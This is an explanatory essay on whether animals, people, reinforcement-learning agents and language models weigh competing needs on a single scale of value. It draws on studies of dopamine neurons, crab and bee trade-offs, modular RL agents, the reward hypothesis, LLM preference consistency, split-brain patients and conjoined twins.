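In the preprint *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) looked for where needs affect the brain's response to rewards. They recorded from mice's midbrain dopamine neurons, which help animals learn about rewards and work for them. The mice heard one tone when food was available and another when water was available, and had five seconds to put their nose in the correct port.

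Most of the neurons responded to both tones (72 per cent of 84 neurons in hungry mice and 62 per cent of 69 in thirsty mice). Neurons that responded strongly to one tone tended to respond strongly to the other. But hunger increased only the response to the food tone. A drug that activated the hunger neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that drive eating, had the same effect in mice that had eaten and drunk freely. Their average response to the food tone rose to about two and a half times its previous size, while the response to the water tone did not change significantly.

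The same dopamine neurons respond to food and to water, and they respond more to whichever the animal lacks. This is much what one would expect if animals compared the two in a common currency. The experimenters think the adjustment for need must happen before the signal reaches these neurons, because making the neurons generally more excitable would have strengthened both responses.

This overlap in neural responses does not show that the mice compared food with water. Mamaligas and colleagues tested them when they were hungry or thirsty but never both, and offered one reward at a time. Nobody knows whether a mouse would be indifferent between food and water that produced equal responses in these neurons. The responses might instead affect how quickly the mouse moves or how much it learns. Earlier work found that largely separate groups of dopamine neurons respond to food and water after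 the animal swallows them, so the overlap does not hold at every stage.

### When one need suppresses another

Animals can also settle a conflict by letting one need weaken another directly. *A Single NPFR Neuropeptide F Receptor Neuron That Regulates Thirst Behaviors* (2025) describes a group of neurons in fruit flies that does this. When experimenters activated these neurons, flies that had already drunk enough looked for more water and ate much less. The neurons could settle a conflict in favour of water without representing the value of food, much as the sea slug's hormone protects its eggs.

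In *Toggling between food-seeking and self-preservation behaviors via hypothalamic response networks*, De Araujo Salgado, Li and colleagues (2023) studied mice that had to look for food near a predator. The greater the threat, the less the mice looked for food and the less they ate. Neurons that respond to danger reduced the activity of the hunger neurons. Hunger also affected how the mice responded to danger, since those that needed more calories looked harder for food despite the threat.

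Hunger affects some kinds of pain and not others. The Transmitter reports that Betley's team found in 2018 that hungry mice spent less time licking an inflamed paw, but reacted as usual to brief pain from heat or pressure. Activating about 300 hunger neurons that connect to a region involved in pain almost completely stopped the longer-lasting pain from inflammation. In these experiments, brief pain seems to have had something like a fixed priority over hunger. But the mice could still have been using a single scale if hunger was never strong enough to outweigh that pain.

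The mice near the predator are harder to interpret. If hunger and fear each weaken the other in proportion to their strength, the stronger one will usually win, and the animal will give up safety for food at a fairly regular rate. Though some would call this a comparison on a common scale, the connections between hunger and fear could produce that rate without fixing how either trades against thirst or cold. A single scale, unlike several pairwise arrangements, would require all these rates to be consistent with each other, and none of these experiments measured enough of them to check.

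### The dispute over the orbitofrontal cortex

Many neuroscientists have looked for a common currency in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025), single neurons there respond to the size of an expected reward, and their response to an odour falls once a monkey has drunk its fill of the associated juice. On the value theory, the region represents the values of options so that the animal can choose between them.

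In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that these findings do not establish the theory. Neurons that become more active as an option gets better might reflect attention, a planned movement or how vigorously the animal will act, since all of these tend to increase with value. Experimenters also have to infer values from choices, and different ways of measuring a preference often give different answers. Hayden and Niv think that animals and people usually choose without calculating values. They might use a shortcut, such as comparing options on the most important feature and moving to the next only if the first doesn't decide between them. Or they might learn directly which action to take.

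In a simple case of learning directly, a mouse turns left when hungry because turning left has worked before. Each success makes it more likely to turn left again, but the mouse never records how good turning left is. Sripada replies that the mouse must still add up different kinds of success, such as finding food and finding safety, on one scale to determine how much to strengthen the action. He calls this a common currency at the learning phase. He thinks people who use shortcuts often choose the shortcut by its expected value, though he concedes that they don't then choose directly between the options by value.

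Sripada's reply makes the view easier to defend but less informative about what happens when an animal chooses. A mouse could have learned all its habits from a single reward signal and now follow them without comparing anything. Even if it used one scale while learning, it may not compare hunger with thirst when it feels both.

Researchers have tested the region's role by switching it off, with conflicting results. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, let mice choose between different juices in varying amounts. Inactivating the outer part of the region erratically changed how much the mice valued one juice relative to another and made their choices more variable. But Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found no effect on rats' choices from inactivating the inner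 part, and had earlier found none from inactivating the outer part. The inactivation of the inner part did disrupt the same rats' behaviour in a different task, which shows that it had worked.

Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, think instead that the orbitofrontal cortex represents how a task or environment is organised, which an animal needs to predict outcomes, including valuable ones. On their view, the region isn't necessary for simple choices between things whose value the animal has experienced directly. This fits the results with rats better than those with mice. Even if the region turned out to be unnecessary, a common scale could exist elsewhere. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) lists value signals in several other parts of the brain, and similar interventions there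 also influence choice.

More recent recordings suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex compares individual attributes of options rather than whole options. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) trained two monkeys to choose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in how likely the monkey was to receive them. A pair of coloured bars represented each drink, one for sweetness and one for probability. For some colours a taller bar was better, and for others a shorter one was.

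The colours helped to reveal how the monkeys chose. The monkeys seem to have compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, because they made more mistakes when the two sweetness bars followed opposite rules, and also when the two probability bars did. If they had first worked out the overall value of each drink, they should instead have had trouble when the two bars for one drink followed opposite rules.

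The neural results were similar. Of the 322 neurons that Perkins and Rich recorded, only about 10 per cent at any time reflected both features of the chosen drink together, while 20 to 30 per cent reflected a single feature. When a monkey looked at one sweetness bar, neurons that became more active with a better value on that bar tended to become less active with a better value on the other sweetness bar. The pattern reversed when the monkey looked at the other bar.

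These results count against the claim that the region compares total values, at least in this task. But the monkeys gave weight to both features, so when one drink was sweeter and the other more probable, they still needed some way to decide whether the extra sweetness was worth the lower probability. Comparing feature by feature also works only if the options share features, as two juices do. A hungry and thirsty mouse has no shared feature on which to compare relief from hunger with relief from thirst. Perkins and Rich leave open how animals choose in such cases, but suggest that animals may need total values or may accept or reject each option separately.

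### Trade-offs as signs of feeling

Some biologists use trade-offs to investigate whether animals can feel pain. Many animals have nociception, the detection of damage or potential damage, which can trigger a reflex without any feeling. *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light* (2024), about shore crabs, explains the reasoning. A pure reflex should not depend on what else the animal wants, so a hungry animal near food should pull away from something harmful just as a well-fed one does. If the response does depend on the animal's other needs, information about the harm must interact with those needs at some higher level. Pain in humans works like this, since people will put up with more of it for something they want badly enough.

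Experiments on hermit crabs show the difference between a reflex and a trade-off in a single animal. Hermit crabs live in the empty shells of other animals and prefer some kinds of shell to others. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (2025) describes two studies from 2009 in which Appel and Elwood gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. In one, they raised the voltage gradually. The type of shell did not affect the voltage at which a crab first flinched, but crabs left less preferred shells at a lower voltage than preferred ones. The flinch therefore looks like a reflex, while leaving depended on what the crab would lose. In the other study, the voltage stayed the same, and more crabs left the less preferred shells.

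Bumblebees make a similar trade-off from memory. According to *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022), bees avoided painfully hot feeders less when those feeders had sweeter sugar solution than the unheated ones. The bees chose where to feed using cues they had learned to associate with heat and sweetness. Because they relied on memory and not just a reflex response to heat, the trade-off must take place in their central nervous system.

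Neither experiment shows that the animals have a general scale of value. A better shell might raise the level of shock at which a crab leaves, just as a stiffer spring raises the force needed to open a door. Comparing two types of shell can show that the shell affects when the crab leaves, but it can't establish a rate of exchange that also holds for food or safety. The bee experiment comes closer because sweetness and heat both influenced the choice between feeders, but it too tested only one benefit against one harm.

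A trade-off could show that an animal weighs harms against benefits without showing that it feels either. A chess program gives up a pawn for a better position by comparing numbers, and hardly anyone thinks it feels the loss. Inferring feelings from a trade-off requires a further premise, which Cabanac's view would supply. He thought that animals compare their needs on a scale of pleasure and displeasure. If he were right, an animal that traded heat against sugar would feel both. But his best evidence came from people who could report what they felt, which bees can't do.

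The bumblebee study calls its result consistent with a capacity for pain but "not a formal proof", and recommends taking the possibility seriously in laboratories and conservation. The shore crab study says that no single criterion can settle whether an animal feels pain, and that the case has to rest on accumulated evidence.

Some other evidence comes from behaviour that involves no trade-off. *Animal sentience* (2022) reports that crabs and crayfish given serotonin avoid the bright arms of a maze, and that human anti-anxiety drugs reduce this avoidance. It also reports that crabs and shrimp have tended or rubbed their wounds, though one study failed to find this. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (2025) describes bees that had learned to expect a reward from some signs and not from others. When they then met an ambiguous sign, they approached it less readily after a simulated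 predator attack and more readily after an unexpected reward. A mechanism that only changed how much harm a bee would accept could not explain this, because the ambiguous sign involved no harm.

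## Do artificial agents do better with one reward or several?

Researchers have to infer from an animal's choices and brain activity whether it compares its needs on one scale. But they can build artificial agents with and without a single scale and see which do better. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning.

A programmer can give an agent several needs in two ways. A monolithic design combines the needs into a single reward before the agent learns, as Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic model does. The agent then learns one value for each action, which estimates the total future reward from taking it. A modular design gives each need its own module. The hunger module gets a reward only for food and the thirst module only for water, so they learn different values for the same actions, and the agent combines these values when it acts.

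A modular agent needs a rule for arbitrating between its modules. Suppose it can go to a store of food, a pool of water or some juicy berries, and its modules value the three actions as follows.

| Action | Hunger module | Thirst module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go north to the food | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go east to the water | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Go west to the berries | 7 | 6 | 13 |

If the agent adds the values, it goes to the berries, though neither module ranks them first. If it follows whichever module gives the highest single value, it goes north, and its thirst makes no difference.

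Adding the modules' values finds the compromise, but the choice depends on the units, as in the homeostatic model. If the thirst module's values were all four times as large, the water would beat the berries by 32 to 31. So a modular agent that adds its values also uses a common scale, though it applies the scale to actions instead of rewards. Letting each module vote for its highest-valued action would avoid the need for a common scale, but the berries would get no votes.

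### Four needs in a small world

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared the two designs in a simulated grid. Each of four resources was most plentiful near a different corner. The agent started in the centre and could move one square at a time. It could detect the resources in its own square and the eight around it. It could also detect four internal variables, which stood for things like water and blood sugar. Each variable started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step unless the agent found the matching resource. The resources never ran out, but an agent that stayed in one corner would meet one need while the other three got worse. The agent had a single run of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

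The monolithic agent had one neural network and a single reward based on the homeostatic formula. The modular agent had four smaller networks, one for each need, with about as many adjustable parameters in total. Each module received the same information as the monolithic agent, but its reward depended on only one variable. The modular agent chose each move by adding the modules' values.

The experimenters first compared how much random exploration each agent needed. An agent that always does what currently seems best may never discover something better, so programmers usually make it act at random some of the time. Both agents began by moving randomly, and the experimenters varied how long the share of random moves took to fall to 1 per cent, from a single step to 10,000 steps. The monolithic agent did better when it had longer to explore, but the length of this period hardly mattered for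 the modular agent. Even with almost no random moves, the modular agent did as well as the best monolithic agents or better. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's goals help the other modules explore. When the hunger module's values send the agent to the food, the thirst module also learns about squares that thirst alone would never have led the agent to visit.

Halfway through the run, the experimenters fixed one internal variable at 20, far above any level the agents had encountered. The monolithic agent's other three variables moved away from their set points and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept its other three stable.

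The reward formula may partly explain this second result. The monolithic agent's drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of its deviations. If one variable is 2 units short and the rest are at their set points, correcting it reduces the drive from √16 to 0, a reward of 4. But if another variable is stuck 15 units from its set point, the same correction reduces the drive only from √(50,625 + 16) to √50,625, a reward of about 0.04, so the agent gains almost nothing by looking after its other needs. The modules don't have this problem because each one's reward depends on a single variable. A monolithic agent rewarded for reducing a plain sum of squared deviations wouldn't have it either, since the stuck variable would cancel out. The result is therefore better evidence against this way of combining needs than against combining them at all.

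The group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports simulations in a wider range of environments. The modular agents again explored without needing random moves and coped better when the environment changed. They also remained good at keeping their variables stable as the number of needs increased. The paper attributes these advantages to the exploration and to the modules' more efficient representation of what they learn. It suggests the same principles may explain why people have long described humans as having "multiple selves".

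The simulations give a reason for an agent to learn about its needs separately, but a module that learns about water is more like one of Minsky's processes than a self. It is a subagent because it has its own goal, but it can't reflect on that goal or plan with the other modules. In *You are both one self and many selves*, the philosopher Luke Roelofs distinguishes the personas that emerge from a person's mental processes from the substrate that underlies them, and argues that the personas can conflict while the substrate remains unified. The modular agent is unified in a similar way, because its modules all contribute to a single sum that determines its move.

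### Modules that plan as if they were alone

Adding the modules' values can also make the agent as a whole behave suboptimally. Each module in Dulberg's agent estimates the value of an action as if the agent will then always do what is best for that module's need, which can't be true for every module. Russell and Zimdars recognised this problem in 2003 in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

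*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that an agent that adds up the values from separate modules can end up waiting forever. Suppose an agent can take food worth 10, take water worth 8, or wait, and taking either ends the episode. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 for each step of delay. The hunger module assigns waiting a value of 9, based on taking the food at the next step, and the thirst module assigns it 7.2, based on taking the water. Waiting therefore totals 16.2, which is more than the 10 for taking the food now, so the agent waits. The totals are the same at every step, so it never eats or drinks.

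The agent gets stuck because it counts two future rewards when it can have only one. Laroche and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, but the cause is different. Here the food is plainly better than the water, and adding some randomness to the agent's choices would not fix the problem.

Dulberg's agents were partly protected from this because they were short-sighted. The experimenters used a discount factor of 0.5, which had worked best for the monolithic agent. At 0.5, waiting in the example would be worth only 9, so the agent would take the food. But a reward ten steps away would count for less than a thousandth of its full value. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about modular agents that have to plan far ahead.

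An agent that does act can still miss the better option. Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, object to Dulberg's method with an example in which one path leads to the most of one juice and another to the most of a second. If the agent cares equally about both juices, the left path is worth 3.5 and the right path 4.5. Adding the modules' values gives 5 for each path, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better one.

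One way to correct the modules' estimates is for each module to learn the value of what the agent actually goes on to do. Russell and Zimdars found that this produces the best behaviour for the agent as a whole. But Mahajan and Seymour point out that it makes learning unstable when priorities keep changing, because the agent's estimates for one juice can get worse while it is pursuing the other.

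Laroche and colleagues tested two alternatives in a maze where the agent collected fruit and avoided two ghosts. When each module's values were calculated as if all future moves would be random, the agent never got stuck, but it became too cautious to collect fruit efficiently near the ghosts. It did better when the values were calculated as if the agent would keep choosing by the sum of all the modules' values. In theory, this second method produces the best overall behaviour if every module has full information about the situation. Mahajan and Seymour propose adding a penalty for departing from a default way of acting, and show that the agent can then combine separately learned values without this error.

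Modules that learn separately can help an agent, but they work together best when their values account for what the whole agent will do.

### Can one number express every goal?

Even if an agent learns better with several rewards, a single reward might still be able to express everything it is trying to achieve. The claim that one always can is called the reward hypothesis. Michael Bowling and colleagues proved in 2023 that a reward of the standard kind can represent an agent's preferences exactly when those preferences meet five conditions. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third, independence, requires that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds. The fourth, continuity, rules out infinitely large differences in value, and the fifth requires a consistent way of discounting the future.

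Hamidi and Deacon (2025, revised 2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that biological agents violate some of these conditions. They concede that having several drives does not by itself refute the reward hypothesis. A fixed formula can combine the drives into one number. If their importance changes with circumstances, the programmer can include those circumstances in the description of the agent's state. A single reward can therefore account for a mouse that values water more when it is thirsty.

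They think the difficulty comes from limits. An animal dies if its temperature or water level goes too far, so a drive may work more like a requirement to satisfy than a quantity to maximise. Their example is an animal whose goal is to gather food while keeping its risk within a budget. Suppose foraging brings 10 units of food and a 4 per cent risk of death, hiding brings neither food nor risk, and the animal accepts an average risk of at most 2 per cent. Foraging all the time exceeds that limit, so the animal prefers hiding. But it prefers foraging half the time to hiding, because that brings an average of 5 units of food at a risk of exactly 2 per cent. This violates independence, which requires an animal that prefers hiding to foraging to also prefer hiding to any mix of the two.

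No single reward can make foraging half the time better than every other policy. If foraging and hiding have different expected rewards, the animal should always choose the one with the higher reward. A programmer could set the penalty for risk so that the two tie, but then every mixture would be equally good, including those that exceed the budget.

This seems right for a budget on average risk, but it is less clear that animals' drives work this way. A lethal limit on body temperature applies to the animal's actual temperature, which can be part of its state, so a reward could include a large penalty for getting close to the limit. Hamidi and Deacon need evidence that animals follow budgets on average risk.

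Their argument against completeness has less to do with conflicts within a single agent. They point out that evolution produces organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that are suited to different ways of life and that nobody can rank from best to worst. But no single organism has to choose between those ways of life.

Hamidi and Deacon also cite Dulberg's simulations in support of keeping objectives separate. The simulations may show that separate rewards help an agent learn, but they aren't evidence against the reward hypothesis, because the experimenters measured both agents' success with one number, the average total distance of the internal variables from their set points.

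### Trade-offs on paper

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and researchers can ask them directly what they would choose. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) adapted the animal trade-off experiments for nine models, which developers have since replaced. They told each model to choose 1, 2 or 3 and to get as many points as it could. Choosing 3 earned the most points, but they told the model it would also bring a moment of pain. They varied the stated intensity of the pain from 1 to 10 and ran each version 50 times.

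Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly took the points when the pain was mild and mostly gave them up once it passed a certain level. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was. The results were less consistent when the instructions described the pain in words, since Command R+ went back to taking the points when the pain was "excruciating". When the experimenters instead offered pleasure for choosing 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always took the points.

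Hermit crabs that leave their shells in shock experiments have actually been shocked, whereas the models tested by Keeling and colleagues only received a sentence about pain. Human writing often shows people giving up a small gain to avoid severe pain but not mild pain. A model could learn that pattern and reproduce it without feeling anything. Keeling and colleagues say that their experiment does not test whether models can feel, and that the behavior is weaker evidence of feeling in models than in animals. They conclude that some models may represent in detail how pain and pleasure motivate people.

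### Do their preferences fit one ranking?

More recent studies have tested whether language models' choices are consistent enough to come from a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly gave seven models pairs of options. The models judged which joke was funnier, which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

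A model with a single ranking might sometimes depart from it at random. If such a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, the usual models of random error predict that it will pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The choices violated this rule by more than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task, and they still did so when the experimenters kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

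Chawla and colleagues propose that a model behaves as if it had several consistent rankings and used one of them for each choice. Together, these rankings can produce a cycle, as the animal's rankings for food, water and safety did. Allowing several rankings often improved predictions of the models' choices. In the car dilemmas, the estimated equivalent number of equally common rankings was nearly four for GPT-OSS 20B, one for Gemma 4 31B and about two and a half for human respondents.

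They suggest that a language model may contain something like a parliament of perspectives, inherited from the many people who wrote its training text and judged its answers. The results for cities make this less convincing. OLMo 3 7B seemed to use the equivalent of nearly five different rankings of cities by population, even though only one ranking is correct. That probably reflects patchy knowledge rather than competing values, and something similar could explain part of the inconsistency in the moral choices.

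*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found a different pattern. The study used twelve sets of moral dilemmas, which varied in seriousness and in the order of the options. No model was consistent in all twelve sets, but most of the transitive choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles, and there was little sign that models drew on several rankings. The studies used different tests, which may explain part of the disagreement. Chawla and colleagues asked whether several rankings predicted choices better than one. Several rankings could predict better even if the choices failed a strict test of whether they came from several rankings.

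Language models also give inconsistent estimates of what people want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models estimate how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. Someone who would pay $400 for one flight and $300 for another should be indifferent between the first flight and the second plus $100. The models' estimates often broke such rules by a wide margin, and no single scale of value could reproduce the estimates. This matters for software that chooses on someone's behalf, but it isn't evidence about what the models themselves prefer.

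### What a stated choice shows

A goal is an outcome toward which an agent's behaviour tends, but answering a question about a runaway car doesn't affect what any car does. Even perfectly consistent answers would not show that a model had a goal. For example, a model could rank fifty cities by population without a mistake and have no aims for any of them. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) examines whether the preferences that language models state match the ones their choices reveal.

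A model that gives inconsistent answers may still have goals. Seventeen of the students in Kenneth May's experiment had cyclic preferences about whom to marry, but they presumably still wanted something in a spouse. If a language model uses one ranking in one conversation and another in the next, though, the two rankings need not conflict within either conversation. The model would then be more like two people who answer the same question differently than like the woman who craves a cigarette and wishes she didn't.

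A system would give better evidence of having a goal if it could bring about an outcome and kept working toward it when an experimenter reworded its instructions or blocked its first route. Dulberg's modular agent can't state a preference, but it kept three variables near their set points after the experimenters interfered with the fourth. Hamidi and Deacon would object that an agent whose reward comes from an engineer hardly has agency of its own. But an animal doesn't choose its thirst either, and where a goal came from seems a separate question from whether the agent has it. Hamidi and Deacon could reply that an animal's drives help keep it alive, whereas running out of water only lowers a number in the agent's simulation.

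## Does sharing a body and a budget make one agent?

The modules in Dulberg's simulated agent share one body, but the experimenters wrote the rule that coordinates them. Nobody writes such a rule for a living thing. Perhaps having to share a body and limited resources is enough to produce one, and so to turn many drives into one agent. Finding two agents in one body would show that sharing is not sufficient for unity, and finding one agent whose parts have separate bodies and budgets would show that it is not necessary.

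### Limbs, time, energy and attention

Goals can compete for several kinds of resource, and some of these put more pressure on the competitors to coordinate than others do.

A limb can usually do only one thing at a time, and an animal can't save a limb's idle time for later. Two goals that need incompatible movements of one arm therefore conflict immediately, which is why Sherrington looked for a final common path. Energy is different because a body can store it and use it in small amounts. Two processes can draw on the same reserves for weeks without interfering with each other, and the only sign of competition may be low reserves.

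Sharing an energy budget doesn't make one agent. Spurrett points out that almost any large organism is a habitat for other organisms, which may have hostile interests. A tapeworm lives on what its host eats, and a famine would threaten both, but nobody thinks the worm and the host are a single agent.

Time has to be divided only when something else has to be shared. Two colleagues can each use the whole day unless they both need the same desk. The woman couldn't fit both the application and the visit into her six hours because she had only one body.

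Attention and working memory (the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once) seem more likely than a body or a budget to unify the goals that share them. If two goals take up the same working memory, the agent can at least consider one in light of the other. But the goals might also just displace each other, so that the agent never considers them together.

### Split brains

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. The hemispheres still share a body and a blood supply afterwards, so these "split-brain" patients seem an ideal test of whether sharing those things makes one agent.

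Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began the classic split-brain experiments in the 1960s. The experiments work because each hemisphere receives what a person sees on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand, while the left hemisphere usually controls speech. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical result. An experimenter shows a patient the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says he saw only "dog", but when he uses his left hand to draw what he saw, he draws a fire rather than a hot dog.

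In another experiment, experimenters flashed a digit to the left of a patient known as Joe and asked him to name it. He guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down, for a higher or lower number, until he got it right. In *Split-Brain*, a review by researchers on different sides of the debate, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) suggest that Joe might have known the digit all along and found it hard to put into words, even though the exchange looks like a guessing game between two agents.

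Patients' hands sometimes work against each other outside such experiments. Korsgaard mentions a man who tried to hug his wife with one hand and fended her off with the other. The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes a woman whose doctor asked how many seizures she had suffered since her operation. She held up two fingers of her right hand, and her left hand reached over and forced them down. After several more attempts, she raised three fingers on her right hand and one on her left. When the doctor pointed out the discrepancy, she said that her left hand often did things on its own. Her hands then fought until she burst into tears.

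These cases seem to show two agents in one body, but it might be that no agent controlled the woman's left hand. Some people who have not had this surgery also have a hand that acts compulsively, and according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter thinks that probably no agent controls the hand in those cases. De Haan and colleagues say that such incidents occur mainly soon after surgery. Later, most patients seem to behave normally and say they feel unchanged, though researchers have not systematically observed their daily lives in much detail.

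Normal behaviour is also hard to interpret. In a post about her book, Schechter asks what conflicting intentions would look like in two thinkers who share a body. If they gave incompatible orders, the patient might stand still, and an observer would call it indecision. WashU's *Splitting the difference* (2018) reports on a study of six patients who all had serious difficulties at home. One hand would interfere with the other while a patient was dressing, and some patients were so indecisive that making breakfast took hours. Either a conflict between two agents or indecision in one could explain the slow breakfasts.

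### One agent with divided vision?

More recent experiments have challenged the idea that split-brain patients are two agents. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. As in earlier studies, the patients could not compare something on their left with something on their right. But they could report the presence of an object wherever it appeared, and they did much better than chance at saying where and what it was. They did equally well whether they responded with the left hand, the right hand or speech, even on trials where they felt confident.

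Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers. A summary from Oxford University Press (2017) describes the patient as one agent who sees everything and controls the whole body, but can't combine what is on the left with what is on the right. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync.

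Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) gave a different explanation, which they call cross-cueing. One hemisphere might start a slight movement of the eyes or face, producing a sensation that the other can use. If an object can appear in only four places, two yes-or-no signals are enough to convey where it is. De Haan and colleagues discuss two other possibilities, which could both be true alongside cross-cueing. Information might cross through deeper connections that surgeons leave intact, and each hemisphere might have some control over the arm on its own side.

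*Consciousness after split-brain surgery* (Schechter and Bayne, 2021) describes Pinto as inferring a single agent from the patient's accurate responses, and a single consciousness from the single agent. Both steps are open to doubt. Two agents could coordinate well enough to give accurate responses, and one agent might act on information it wasn't conscious of.

Bekir and colleagues then tested three patients with complete cuts and found the older pattern. When an experimenter touched one of their fingers, the patients correctly indicated the place with the same hand in 36 of 38 attempts. When they had to indicate the matching place with the other hand, they succeeded in only 7 of 41 attempts, no better than guessing. One woman insisted that she felt nothing when she held an object in her left hand, although she could accurately locate touches on that hand using the same hand.

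Bekir and colleagues found no sign of the unified control that Pinto's team reported. But they ran few trials and used different tasks, and one of their three patients followed spoken instructions about equally well with either hand. They also tested their patients between six months and three years after surgery. According to Discover, Pinto's patients had surgery decades before testing, and his team accepted that the patients might have since developed ways to reintegrate information. Both teams could therefore be right about their own patients.

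### One centimetre of fibres

Bekir and colleagues also tested a fourth patient, whose surgeon had meant to cut the whole corpus callosum. Fernandez (2025) explains in *New findings in split-brain science* that the surgeon stopped because an artery was becoming congested, leaving about a centimetre of fibres at the back. Those fibres usually connect visual areas, so the researchers expected the patient to combine what he saw but not what he felt. But he passed every test, matching touches across his hands ten times out of ten and naming four of the five objects he held in his left hand.

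In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found the same contrast in brain scans. Activity in the two hemispheres remained coordinated in patients with partial cuts, while complete cuts widely disrupted this coordination. The researchers think the fourth patient's brain rerouted its connections during the six years after his operation.

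In both this patient and the woman who said she felt nothing, the two hemispheres share one body and one blood supply. The main difference is that his hemispheres can still exchange information directly. Sharing a body therefore can't explain why he is more integrated than she is. This doesn't show that she is two agents, because the tests measured whether information crossed between her hemispheres, not whether each made its own decisions.

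The evidence on attention is similarly mixed. De Haan and colleagues report that in split-brain patients, each hemisphere can search its own side of a display independently. But when patients have to notice two things in quick succession, the first can make them miss the second even if it appears on the other side, so the hemispheres share some limits. Separate attention wouldn't prove that there are separate agents anyway, because each hemisphere also tracks moving objects on its own side in people with intact brains, who don't seem to be two agents.

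De Haan and colleagues propose a more direct test of agency. A patient would choose freely among four options and show the choice by imagining a particular activity, while a scanner read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent choosers should agree only about a quarter of the time. Unrelated choices would be strong evidence of two agents, but agreement would be weaker evidence of one, because two agents with the same memories and tastes might often choose alike. Until someone runs tests of this kind, de Haan and colleagues think the evidence is insufficient to determine whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two.

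### Two thinkers and one person

Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, argues that a split-brain patient has two minds but is still one person. On her view, the patient's two centres of agency are two agents, so one person can be two agents.

Schechter counts a split-brain patient as one person because of how people think of themselves. People normally distinguish themselves from others partly because each of them feels only one body from the inside and can move only that body directly. Schechter points out that the two thinkers in a split-brain patient feel and move the same body, so neither thinks of the other as someone else.

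Korsgaard argues that having one body forces a person to unify her motives. Schechter instead considers the shared body important because it keeps two thinkers from telling themselves apart, whether or not they agree about what to do.

One might object that two people can fail to notice each other and still be two people. Suppose two lighthouse keepers work alternate nights and never meet, and each thinks he wrote the other's logbook entries and forgot. Schechter could reply that either keeper could discover his mistake by staying up to see who came in, whereas the hemispheres have no second body to discover. Her reply makes it reasonable to call the patient one person. But if she is right that the patient also contains two agents, sharing a body is not enough to make one agent.

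### Conjoined twins

Conjoined twins are a clearer case because we can tell there are two of them without an experiment. Abby and Brittany Hensel, American twins born in 1990, have two heads and two spinal cords but one pair of arms and one pair of legs. Each twin feels and controls one side of the body. They have learned to walk, swim, type and ride a bicycle together. They also drive, and each had to pass the test and get her own licence. When they became schoolteachers, they said they expected to receive one salary because they would be doing one person's job.

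The Hensels share their legs, bloodstream, hours and salary. They are still two people with different tastes and opinions, and when Abby married in 2021, Brittany did not. Their case is strong evidence that sharing a body and a budget is not enough to make one agent.

The way the Hensels ride a bicycle also raises a difficulty for Thompson. In *Body as the Unity of Action*, he argues that reaching for a cup, tilting it and swallowing make up a single action only if one body does them all. If one person handled the cup and another swallowed, he says, there would be no unified action of drinking. But the Hensels each control one leg when they cycle, and this looks like one unified action by two people. Thompson also says, following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that a body's unity is an ongoing task rather than something given from the start. That fits the twins well, since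 they had to learn to move as one body, though they remained two people.

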